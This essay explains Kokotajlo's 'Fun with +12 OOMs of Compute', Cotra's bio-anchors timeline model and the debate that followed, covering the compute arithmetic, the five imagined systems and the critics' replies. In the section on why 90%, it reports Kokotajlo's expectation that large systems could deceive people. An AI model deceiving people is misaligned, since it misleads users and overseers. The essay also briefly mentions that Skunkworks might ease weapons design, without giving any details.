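# Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" and the case for short AI timelines

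## The forecast Kokotajlo was answering and the question he asked

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is an essay about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will transform the world ("short" timelines put that date soon). Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying timelines for a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 1 March 2021 (Kokotajlo, 2021). He asked readers to imagine the AI methods of 2020 running on a trillion times more computing power, sketched five systems that researchers might build with it, and put the chance of a world-changing result at 90%. He argued that anyone who agreed with him should expect such AI earlier than Ajeya Cotra did, whose forecast, usually called "bio anchors", had a median date of about 2050.

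A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step by a computer. The computing power, or "compute", used to train a model is measured in total FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system of 2019, each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs is a trillion times more. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified this as a tenfold increase in economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25 (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*).

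### Bio anchors

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk and wanted to know how urgent the risk was. In September 2020 she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong and asked readers not to share the key graphs because the numbers were still changing. People argued about the report for years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander later called it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

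Cotra's model has two parts. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the knowledge of 2020. She expressed this estimate as a probability distribution over possible amounts, called the requirements distribution. She then estimated, for each year, how much compute someone would be able and willing to buy, and how much improved methods would have reduced the requirement. The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that the compute available by then would cover, after accounting for the improved methods.

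In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil had already estimated the brain's computing power and asked when a machine that powerful would be cheap, which gave them dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out training, which takes more computation than running the finished program. A computer that could run a mind is no use until somebody finds the program, and training is how machine learning finds it.

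Cotra did start her estimate from the brain, though. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, based on roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, at a few FLOP per firing. Cotra's estimate for a transformative model was one OOM higher, at 10^16 FLOP per second. Engineers tend to do a couple of OOMs worse than evolution (she compared cameras with eyes), but a model could transform the economy without matching everything a brain does.

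The remaining question is how much of evolution's work the engineers would have to repeat. The lowest estimate assumes they repeat none of it. A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second has done 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar took. If researchers could write down a learning algorithm as good as a baby's, training might take roughly that much compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set the centre of this "lifetime anchor" about a thousand times higher and still found it hard to believe. AlphaStar had needed the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. She also reasoned that if TAI took so little compute, some rich company would probably have built it already. So she ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to everything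 up to 10^27.

Cotra's highest estimate was for the compute needed to repeat all of evolution. She multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment (mostly those of tiny worms), and got 10^41 FLOP. She thought this was very likely to be enough. By this accounting, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, and AlphaStar could do much more than the first jellyfish.

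### Horizon length

Between those ends Cotra put the cases that she took most seriously, in which researchers train a neural network of about the brain's size by roughly current methods. The cost is then a product of three things:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of running the model) × (seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

She based the last term on scaling laws, the measured regularities in how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. She took this term to rise with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. The middle term, the horizon length, is how long the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. A language model finds out as soon as it guesses a word, while a StarCraft player may wait ten minutes to see who won, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. An animal under natural selection gets its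 result after years, when it has reproduced or failed to.

Cotra's medians work out at very roughly 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon, so the compute required would be some thirty million times larger if a horizon of a year is needed than if a second is enough.

Her argument for expecting long horizons is that a model that speeds up growth tenfold has to take over jobs or research that its training data did not fully cover, so it must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient than that and had not improved much in decades. GPT-3 had read as much as a human could in about 3,000 years and was still less useful than a human at nearly every job involving language. So researchers would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, as evolution did with animals. In evolution, feedback on an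 animal's learning came once per generation, so the natural first guess is that each data point would take months or years.

Cotra also gave reasons why the guess might be far too high. A model can imitate experts, or take its reward from people who know which small steps help later. It can combine short pieces of reasoning into long ones. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, for example, beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes although it had trained with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra did not claim to know how these considerations would balance out. In one toy calculation, she assumed that a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the skills with the quickest feedback, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next quickest, and so on. The average horizon was 15 minutes with a fraction of 0.8 and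 4.4 years with a fraction of 0.2. Nobody in 2020 had evidence that could show which of those two was closer to the truth, which seems to me the best single defence of a wide distribution.

Her six anchors, with the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about 32, scaled up | 10^28 | 5% |
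| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after a year or more | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

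Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. She told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that nearly all the criticism she got was about them. With equal weights, her median was much the same, but her odds for the next five or ten years were quite different.

### From compute to a date

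Cotra used three trends to turn the distribution into a date. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 to a ceiling of 1% of GDP, roughly a trillion dollars, around 2050. And she expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed to reach the same performance every two to three years. She was least sure of this last trend, and her estimate proved much too slow.

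A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose, as Cotra did, that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. If the price halves ten times by 2050, a dollar then buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and a trillion dollars buys 4 × 10^32. Better algorithms would have to cut a requirement of 10^35 FLOP by a factor of 250 to reach that level. That is about eight halvings, which take 16 to 24 years from 2020. With these round numbers, the compute a trillion dollars buys meets the requirement a little before 2050. Cotra's own curves flatten over time, which pushes that date later.

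Ajeya Cotra's model, run with her best-guess settings, gives a probability of about 46% by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The model's median fell just after 2050, and Cotra rounded it to 2050 for TAI itself.

Commenting on the *Draft report*, Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He compared it to a proper climate model, and other forecasts to extending a line through past temperatures. He thought people should put their own beliefs into Cotra's framework and use the result, rather than average its answer with those of other methods. He believed the requirements distribution should be shifted substantially toward lower amounts of compute.

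Kokotajlo had smaller complaints too, but found that they hardly mattered. Cotra expected compute to get cheaper more slowly than in the past, which he doubted. But when he put the historical trend into her spreadsheet, the median only moved to about 2045. So he wrote about the distribution instead.

### The Compute Fairy

In Kokotajlo's story, a Compute Fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 10^12 times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens, but DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP where they really used 10^23 on AlphaStar and GPT-3. Ordinary academic and industrial projects use about 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^20.

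Question One is what AI projects could build in that world. He suggested readers set a timer for five minutes and write down their own ideas before looking at his five. Question Two is how likely TAI is to appear there by the end of 2020. He asked readers to ignore side effects of the magic, such as researchers taking AI safety more seriously or deciding they live in a simulation.

Question Two stands in for the question of how probable it is that training a transformative model with 2020's ideas takes 10^35 FLOP or less. That probability is the share of the requirements distribution below 10^35, so Cotra had in effect already answered it. Kokotajlo measured her published graph and found the median at roughly 10^35, which makes her answer about 50%. He wrote that he would be surprised if the true figure were under 45% or over 55%. The table supports his reading, since the three anchors with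 the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, those above the medium horizon hold another 35%, and the midpoint falls inside the medium-horizon range.

The story fits the statistic well, if a little loosely. Cotra's requirement allowed researchers two to five years to work out a design, and the story allows about five. But researchers who can run every experiment at a trillion times the scale would presumably also discover methods unknown in 2020, so the answer to Question Two ought to be somewhat higher than the share it stands for.

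Kokotajlo wanted a sharper form of the old argument over whether more compute alone would be enough. Unlimited compute trivially would be, so the argument needs a limit, but the limit doesn't have to be 10^35. He suggested debating 10^29 in a group where everyone finds 10^35 ample, and 10^41 in a group where nobody does.

### What a different answer does to the date

Kokotajlo fitted a reader's answer into Cotra's model by keeping the shape of her curve on each side of 10^35 and changing only how much probability each side holds. An answer of 80% multiplies the probability below 10^35 by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the probability above it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. An amount of compute that had a 10% chance of being enough now has a 16% chance, and one that had a 30% chance now has 48%.

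The forecast dates also change, because each year in the model corresponds to an amount of compute within reach. In Cotra's spreadsheet, the probability reached 30% a bit after 2040. The probability by then is now 48%, which is close to a median, so the median date moves from just after 2050 to about 2040. The probability by 2036 rises from about 20% to 32%.

Kokotajlo thought this understated the shift, because his own answer was 90% and he had already lowered it out of caution. By the same arithmetic, however, raising the answer from 80% to 90% makes the new median only perhaps two years earlier. The multiplier becomes 1.8, which puts the median at Cotra's old 28% mark instead of her old 31% mark.

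His other reason is stronger. Proportional scaling makes the probability density drop suddenly to a quarter of its value at exactly 10^35, and there is no reason to expect such a drop there. A smooth curve with 80% of its area below 10^35 would already be falling as it approached that point. More of the probability would then lie at lower amounts of compute, and the median would come somewhat before 2040. How much earlier depends on how the probability is distributed below 10^35. Two readers could both answer 80% to Question Two yet expect TAI many years apart, if one put most of that 80% between 10^33 and 10^35 and the other put most of it below 10^30.

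## Kokotajlo's case: five imagined systems and a 90% answer

Kokotajlo listed his five systems roughly in order of how powerful he thought they would be. He warned readers that he was not an AI scientist and asked them to picture each system as experts would build it. Each system can use 10^35 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP. That is about a billionth of what Kokotajlo allowed each system.

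### OmegaStar

AlphaStar has about 10^8 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A honeybee has about ten times as many synapses, so Kokotajlo compared playing against AlphaStar to playing against a tiny insect. OmegaStar is the same kind of system with 10^7 times as many parameters, for a total of 10^15. That is about the size of a human brain if one parameter stands for one synapse. If OmegaStar needs as much practice as AlphaStar did, learning StarCraft takes 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. He expected it to need less practice, because larger models usually reach a given level with less data.

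OmegaStar then learns the other games on Steam, an online store with about 30,000 of them, and gets as much time on each as AlphaStar had on StarCraft. Training rotates among the games, since a network that moves on from one game for good tends to lose the skill. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo estimated that this would take 10^34 FLOP, a tenth of the budget. Multiplying it out gives 3 × 10^34, nearer a third, which still leaves plenty. He used some of the rest to train the system to predict the next word of everything on the internet, missing words, hidden pieces of images, and later parts of videos. After that, billions of people chat and play with the system, and training rewards it for keeping them engaged. Kokotajlo still had compute left when he ran out of ideas for using it.

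The design depends on such a large network learning general skills from 30,000 games rather than separate habits for each one. Kokotajlo hoped this would happen, but wrote only that "maybe" it would. Some people he consulted worried that AlphaStar's type of network might get worse with size, because the training signal can fade as it passes through the network. They all agreed, though, that a bigger version would probably need less data.

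### Amp(GPT-7)

GPT-7 is an imaginary successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points from the world's text, audio and video. Both numbers are almost 6 OOMs above GPT-3's. According to the scaling laws of the time, 4 OOMs more parameters and data than GPT-3 would already give near-optimal text prediction and near-optimal scores on the tasks in OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper. GPT-3's prediction error was about half of GPT-1's, and GPT-7's would be about a quarter of GPT-3's, so Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-3 happening twice more.

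"Amp" is short for amplification, which means getting more out of a model by splitting a task among many calls to it. The public first writes a huge library of functions, each a prompt that makes GPT-7 do one job, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones, making a plan, or scoring a text for accuracy. To check an article, one function splits it into paragraphs, another pulls out the factual claims, another writes a search query for each claim, and another compares the claim with the results. A function that writes articles can then use the whole checker as a single step. Further training on the library teaches GPT-7 to choose functions itself and to write new ones. Kokotajlo called the result a "bureaucracy". In its fullest form, it runs continuously, keeps notes for later use, makes and carries out plans, and has a text file of its goals.

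Selection then improves the bureaucracies. Engineers run 50,000 variants for 10^8 calls each, which is about three years at one call per second. They copy and vary the ones that did best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo assumed 6 FLOP per parameter for each call:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 6 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, found two mistakes in this calculation. First, Kokotajlo used 6 FLOP per parameter for the selection, but that is the figure for training, which includes working backwards through the network to adjust it. Running the model takes 2, so the selection takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Second, Kokotajlo wrote that training GPT-7 takes 10^34 FLOP, but it takes 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34, so the design needs the saving from the first correction. Training and selection together come to 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, almost exactly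 the budget.

The other mistake is much bigger and understates the compute the design needs. The formula allows one token (a word or part of a word) per call, but a function that checks facts or makes plans needs far more than that. At 1,000 tokens per call, the selection takes 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. Kokotajlo thanked nostalgebraist for catching the error. A smaller version with 1,600 variants over 1,600 generations would still fit, at about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, but nobody knows whether 1,600 generations are enough, or whether 50,000 would have been. Nostalgebraist's broader complaint was that Kokotajlo had described what goes into the systems but not what comes out of them.

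### Crystal Nights

This design, named after a short story, is for readers who suspect that artificial neural networks lack some essential ingredient, however large they are. Engineers look for that ingredient by rerunning evolution. They build a planet-sized virtual world with better physics and graphics than any video game, and fill it with primitive creatures that have a wide variety of bodies and minds. Each creature has a virtual genome, a library of code for building it, and parents mix their code when they reproduce. The world then runs for up to a billion simulated years.

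Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thought that was plausible because evolution is "pretty dumb", and he proposed several shortcuts:

- Start with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually. He guessed that this saves at least one or two OOMs, since Cotra's average ancestor had a brain the size of a worm's.
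- Give the creatures traits that nature could not. They could come back to life a few times, pass parts of their trained brains to their young, and grow big brains without paying for them in food or difficult births.
- Overrule selection where it helps individuals at the expense of the species. Engineers could stop an arms race over antler size, raise the mutation rate, and shake up a species that has got stuck.
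- Breed for intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that hand out food to whoever solves a puzzle. Dog breeders changed wolves far faster than natural selection would have.

Kokotajlo expected real experts to think of more. Only the head start is quantified, and it covers at most two of the six OOMs, so at least four rest on intuition. The target is also uncertain. An earlier estimate by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman ranged from 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, so the required reduction could be anywhere from a factor of a thousand to a factor of 10^16.

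Cotra's figure also counts only the computation in nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate their environment. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, and a billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds. If the project used all 10^35 FLOP on the environment, it would have about 6,000 FLOP per second for each square metre, far too little for good graphics. The world would have to be much smaller, cruder or younger than the one Kokotajlo described. He did tell a commenter that the physics need not be accurate, as long as it is complex in the right ways.

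In a later exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo asked how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce another species as intelligent as humans. He reasoned that if the answer is under a trillion, Crystal Nights should work, provided it starts with something about as smart as a chimp. The compute budget covers about that many, since a trillion brains a third the size of a human's, running for ten years each, would take roughly 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo suggested that OmegaStar might serve as the chimp. Carlsmith replied that the argument depended heavily on this starting point, and that if OmegaStar got that far, researchers would probably not need to rerun evolution at all. I think Carlsmith is right, and this makes Crystal Nights a weaker backup than it first appears, because the version that fits the budget most comfortably needs another design to have mostly succeeded already.

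### Skunkworks

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that a computer had designed. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, describes the two evolutionary algorithms that engineers used. Such an algorithm generates a design, simulates its performance, varies it and tries again. When the mission's requirements changed during testing, the engineers only had to alter the algorithms slightly. Kokotajlo cited measurements from the project in which a pair of conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency and a pair of evolved ones reached 93%. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

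Skunkworks applies this method to engineering in general. Each simulation gets a million times more compute, and the search tries 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations, which together use all 12 OOMs. A copy of OmegaStar, trained on design as if it were a game, might guide the search.

Kokotajlo was not sure that this would be a big deal. He pointed to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and suggested that Skunkworks might help people design nanomachines. It could also make weapons of mass destruction easier for small states and private groups to build. A commenter who worked in aerospace objected that engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and that more compute doesn't supply it. Kokotajlo basically agreed, though he still expected better simulations to be more useful than the ones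 engineers already had, which is far short of making the economy grow ten times faster.

### Neuromorph

The last design is a rough copy of the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed mathematical description of how a nerve cell fires, takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron. A brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so simulating all of them takes about 10^17 FLOP per second. Based on a 2008 report, Kokotajlo had thought this was the most realistic model available, but Carlsmith later told him that there were more detailed ones.

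No scanner in 2020 could record a living person's brain well enough to reproduce it, so the project scans what it can and fills in the rest at random, within biological limits. It then runs the simulated brain for a year to see if it learns anything. Kokotajlo's guess for the first attempt was "probably gibberish". Simulating one brain for a year takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which he rounded up to 10^25. The project has enough compute for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, and it adjusts the wiring and growth rules as it goes. He thought the search might be manageable because the human genome is too small to hold very complicated instructions for connecting neurons.

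Kokotajlo did not expect the result to resemble the person in the scanner, or even to seem especially human. He pictured a brain that at first works about as well as an ordinary neural network of the same size, then improves as selection rediscovers some of evolution's tricks and finds ways around others. A year is a short trial for this, because a human brain is still a baby's after a year, and the project would have to pick out the promising brains at that age.

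Kokotajlo gave Neuromorph the lowest chance of the five, though still more than 50%, and said he wasn't at all confident in that. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had managed the same thing with a worm that has 302 neurons. Kokotajlo later told Carlsmith that Neuromorph and Skunkworks were less plausible than the rest and added only a little to his total. Both ideas came from Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who read his drafts.

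### Why 90%

When Kokotajlo imagined all five systems running at once, each seemed likely to him to produce something transformative within five years, perhaps immediately. His own reasoning alone would have led him to answer 99%, because he could not think of a reasonably plausible way for all five to fail. His best attempt was that success might depend on some special mental structure so hard to find that even Crystal Nights would miss it. He called 99% "obviously overconfident" and lowered his answer to 90% to allow for unknown problems and for people who disagreed with him.

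That argument rests on failing to imagine the alternative, and he knew it left a gap. He had described the systems but mostly let readers judge what the systems could do. He later explained that he had been short of time and space, and uneasy about arguing in public that particular designs for very powerful AI would succeed.

Kokotajlo's later argument starts from measured trends. Performance had improved smoothly as models grew, and extending those trends to the size of OmegaStar or GPT-7 already gives impressive scores. Larger models had also gained abilities that the trends did not measure, such as learning a new task from a few examples or transferring skills between tasks. Kokotajlo expected these abilities to get stronger with scale and new ones to appear, so the real systems would do more than the extended trends suggest.

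A sceptic could say that people in any decade would have found a trillionfold increase impressive. Kokotajlo replied that before about 2010 there were no such trends to extend. He thought the leading experts of 2010, if shown a description of Amp(GPT-7), would have doubted that it could write a grammatical sentence. This defence works for OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), but he admitted that it gives little support to Neuromorph or Skunkworks, since people could have proposed those in earlier decades with about as much confidence.

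The harder step in the argument is from high scores to a transformed world. When a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked about it, Kokotajlo said he expected OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) to be able to plan, understand their own situation and deceive people. He thought that once they were in wide use, they could automate a significant part of the economy and speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman said he would struggle to tell a story of how OmegaStar would do that. Kokotajlo agreed that somebody should write one, and suggested listing the skills such a system would need, asking whether its training rewards them, and then asking whether the network is big enough and trains for long enough to acquire them. He hadn't done this for any of the five systems.

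### Birds and planes

Two months earlier, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo had answered the objection that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argued that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs whether or not a simple one would work. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough, human brains would look just as they do now, because a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A longer childhood for learning would also mean more years of exposure to predators. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could produce clever special-purpose parts with almost no extra testing.

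Kokotajlo used flight as his example. A sceptic in the 1890s could have correctly pointed out that nobody understood how birds steer or soar without flapping, but Kokotajlo guessed that the timing of powered flight depended instead on how much power engines produced for their weight. His research assistant then collected data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concluded that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it. He thought the corresponding quantities for AI were the size of the network and the length of its training, both of which are abundant in Question Two.

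Kokotajlo called the analogy with flight weak evidence, and wanted somebody to check whether other inventions with a model in nature had followed the same pattern. The analogy is mainly useful for ruling out bad objections. He thought someone who points to a feature of the brain has to show that transformative AI needs that feature and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough compute. He sketched one objection that might meet this standard, based on Cotra's point that neural networks learn far less efficiently than people do. He thought it was a good argument but didn't accept it yet, partly because he hadn't checked its claims. Cotra's case for long horizons rests on the same point, so the analogy doesn't answer the most important part of that case.

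### The poll and the revision to 80%

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* included a poll on Question Two, and the readers who answered overwhelmingly agreed with Kokotajlo. This surprised him, because he had expected some answers of 10% or 20% and a larger group around 50%. But the poll asked for each reader's own view before any allowance for bias, unknown problems or the opinions of others, so their answers should be compared with his 99%. The voters had also just read five vivid descriptions by someone on one side of the question.

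By April 2021 he had talked to several people whose answers were below 80%, and he lowered his own to 80%. He now saw three reasons 12 OOMs might not be enough. The scaling laws might break, as they arguably had for LSTMs, an older type of neural network used for language. Training on long-horizon tasks might be necessary, as Cotra feared. There might also be obstacles he hadn't thought of.

Kokotajlo roughly estimated a 20% chance that the scaling laws would level off within the next 6 OOMs, and an 80% chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail if they did, which makes a 16% chance of both. OmegaStar would probably fail too. This shared risk is a weakness in counting research programmes, as he had done in March. Five independent projects with even chances of success would all fail only about 3% of the time. But the two he could best defend both assume that the scaling laws will hold, and the three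 that depend less on that assumption include the two he trusted least.

Kokotajlo's disagreement with Cotra had also become smaller than their estimates of 80% and 50% suggest. According to Kokotajlo, she told him that 80% seemed plausible to her too, but that she was adjusting downwards to allow for biases and unknown unknowns.

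## Would the systems work? Rohin Shah and other doubters

Kokotajlo asked people with longer timelines to explain why his five systems would fail. Rohin Shah replied in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* in March 2021, starting with Neuromorph, the rough copy of a human brain.

### A worm for three dollars

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If guessing and selection can produce a working brain the size of a human's, Shah argued, they should have produced a worm's already, because a worm costs almost nothing to simulate. He used Kokotajlo's figure for each neuron, gave every simulated worm one day of life, and allowed 100 generations of 100 brains:

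302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

That much computing cost about $3 at the time. Shah linked to *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, a 2014 blog post that explains what was missing. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm's neurons since 1986. But a simple model, in which a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, also needs the weights and thresholds, and nobody had found a way to measure them in a real worm.

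Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph only has to work and doesn't have to copy anyone's brain. He suspected that worm researchers wanted to simulate the worm accurately, and a brute-force search would teach them nothing about it. He also argued that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes may hold separate instructions for each one. Humans have far too many neurons for that, so their genes must rely on more general rules.

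Shah thought this was possible but didn't find it very persuasive. He pointed out that even if a worm were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost $300. Kokotajlo agreed that the factor was probably not much higher than that, perhaps a thousand. Neither wanted to read the worm literature to find out who was right. They discussed a bet, but Shah would take it only if somebody else settled it.

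The $3 figure is too low for a fair comparison. Shah allowed 10,000 brains in all, while Neuromorph tries 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each. A search of that size, with each worm simulated for one day, takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3, and costs $3 million at Shah's price. A large laboratory could have paid for that, but it is too expensive for a casual experiment. The lack of a simulated worm in 2021 was therefore weaker evidence against Neuromorph than it first seems.

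The history of worm simulation gives Kokotajlo's distinction some support. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an early project that used machine learning to adjust each neuron's values until the simulated worm responded to a poke as a real one would. The article criticizes the project because these values had little basis in biology, and finds the same fault in later projects. This would not be a fault for Neuromorph. But Neuromorph needs a brain that learns, and responding to a poke is very far from learning anything useful.

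Newer models combine the wiring map with recordings from live neurons, and some predict motor rhythms or which stimuli a neuron responds to. Researchers still haven't measured many properties of individual neurons and synapses. The fruit fly has become the next test case, and a March 2026 post titled "No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet" links back to *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*.

### Details that nobody has thought of

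The worm argument had lowered Kokotajlo's estimate for Neuromorph somewhat, and he asked Shah what he thought would happen if somebody ran it. Shah expected the engineers to discover that their plan left out a great deal, such as how the neurons should connect to each other, which of them receive the senses' signals, how much of the body, with its hormones, the simulation needs, and whether the brain should start as a baby's or an adult's. He thought they would get gibberish forever if they just picked answers, and would soon run out of compute if they searched over every possible answer.

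Shah didn't claim that any of these would be the real obstacle, and said that good answers to all of them would hardly change his mind. He thought that some of the many details in a project like this would be extremely hard, and that people could find out which ones only by trying. Kokotajlo had some sympathy for this, but still thought it more likely that the search would find something about as good as an ordinary neural network of the same size, since people had told him that neural networks "want to work".

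A former neuroscientist sided with Kokotajlo. With 4 more OOMs of compute he would start from Numenta's simplified model of the cortex, with 9 from a brain simulator called Nengo, and with all 12 from the Blue Brain Project's detailed reconstruction. Shah replied that he couldn't see what the first two could do at 2019 levels of compute that neural networks couldn't. This is a good reply, because Kokotajlo relied on extending trends for his better designs, and there is no trend to extend if a model has to be a trillion times larger before it does anything impressive.

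### What Shah accepted

Shah said he felt much the same about the other four designs. This puzzled Kokotajlo, because Shah had accepted the argument about birds and planes two months earlier. Shah had agreed that the brain's complexity doesn't show that AI needs to be as complex, and had said this was partly why he liked Cotra's approach.

His positive reason for doubt was the argument in Cotra's report that engineers don't usually design much better things than evolution does, that evolution's product took a lot of compute, and that reproducing it with current technology might take more than 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo replied that these claims seemed to him either false, or true but irrelevant, depending on how he read them. He said he would reread the report or talk to Cotra, and the exchange ended there.

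The two men were arguing about different quantities. The flight analogy removes a reason to think that engineers must copy the brain's design, but it doesn't show how much training a simpler design needs. Shah relied on scaling laws for that. He expected neural networks to keep needing more data than people do, because evolution can build knowledge into a brain before birth, while a network has to learn it from data.

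That is a real but limited disagreement with Kokotajlo. Cotra's distribution gives about even odds that 10^35 FLOP is enough. Her report therefore gives good grounds for answering 50% to Question Two, but no grounds for thinking that the systems would probably fail.

### Inputs and outcomes

In January 2023 nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and praised it for asking what one could build with a fixed amount of compute. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much compute it needs, which assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that much compute. There may be an easier way to get the same result, or something better to build with the same amount. The essay's question exposes this assumption, and nostalgebraist said this had changed how he saw bio anchors.

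He found the five examples much less convincing, because they leave readers to assume that so much compute must produce something amazing. He thought the Skunkworks example amounted to the claim that more compute would presumably help with engineering simulations.

He also asked why nobody had tried a small Amp with GPT-3. He proposed about 1,600 variants over 1,600 generations, each running for roughly a day at one call per second. Running GPT-3 takes 2 FLOP for each of its 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, so one token per call gives

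1,600 × 1,600 × 86,400 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about a quarter of GPT-3's training. But nostalgebraist had himself pointed out that a useful call takes many tokens. At 1,000 per call the experiment costs some 250 times as much as training GPT-3, which is a good enough reason for nobody to have done it. A version with 100 variants and 100 generations would have cost about as much as GPT-3 did, and his question is harder to answer for that one.

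Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret (2021), in *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, had made a similar complaint, although they found the scenarios worrying. They asked why GPT-7 would be enough and why GPT-8 or GPT-9 wouldn't be needed. They thought trends justify expecting great progress only on tasks where GPT-3 or its predecessors had already made a leap. Kokotajlo did rely on such tasks, they thought, but he left readers to work this out from a linked article. They also wondered whether people would have to design a reward by hand for every game OmegaStar plays. They found that AlphaStar had learned from recordings of human games, which removes part of the problem.

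Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He told nostalgebraist that the essay was mainly meant to draw attention to the largest disagreement about timelines, and that he had hoped for replies such as "OmegaStar won't work because X". He would have liked an essay on why all five systems would succeed, but he would have preferred one on why they would all fail, because it would tell him something he didn't already believe.

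### The nearest thing to Amp

Since then, engineers have built systems much like Amp. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, produced by the company's AI model, Claude. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. Dozens of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, took 11 days to turn the mathematics into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

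In the first attempt, a researcher gave the agents some direction, and they coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement splits into smaller ones. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then removed both the researcher and the platform. They gave 1,000 agents, one of which led the rest, a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt, and a shared database. The lemmas gave the team a head start, but the agents had to organise the work themselves. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first attempt, and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

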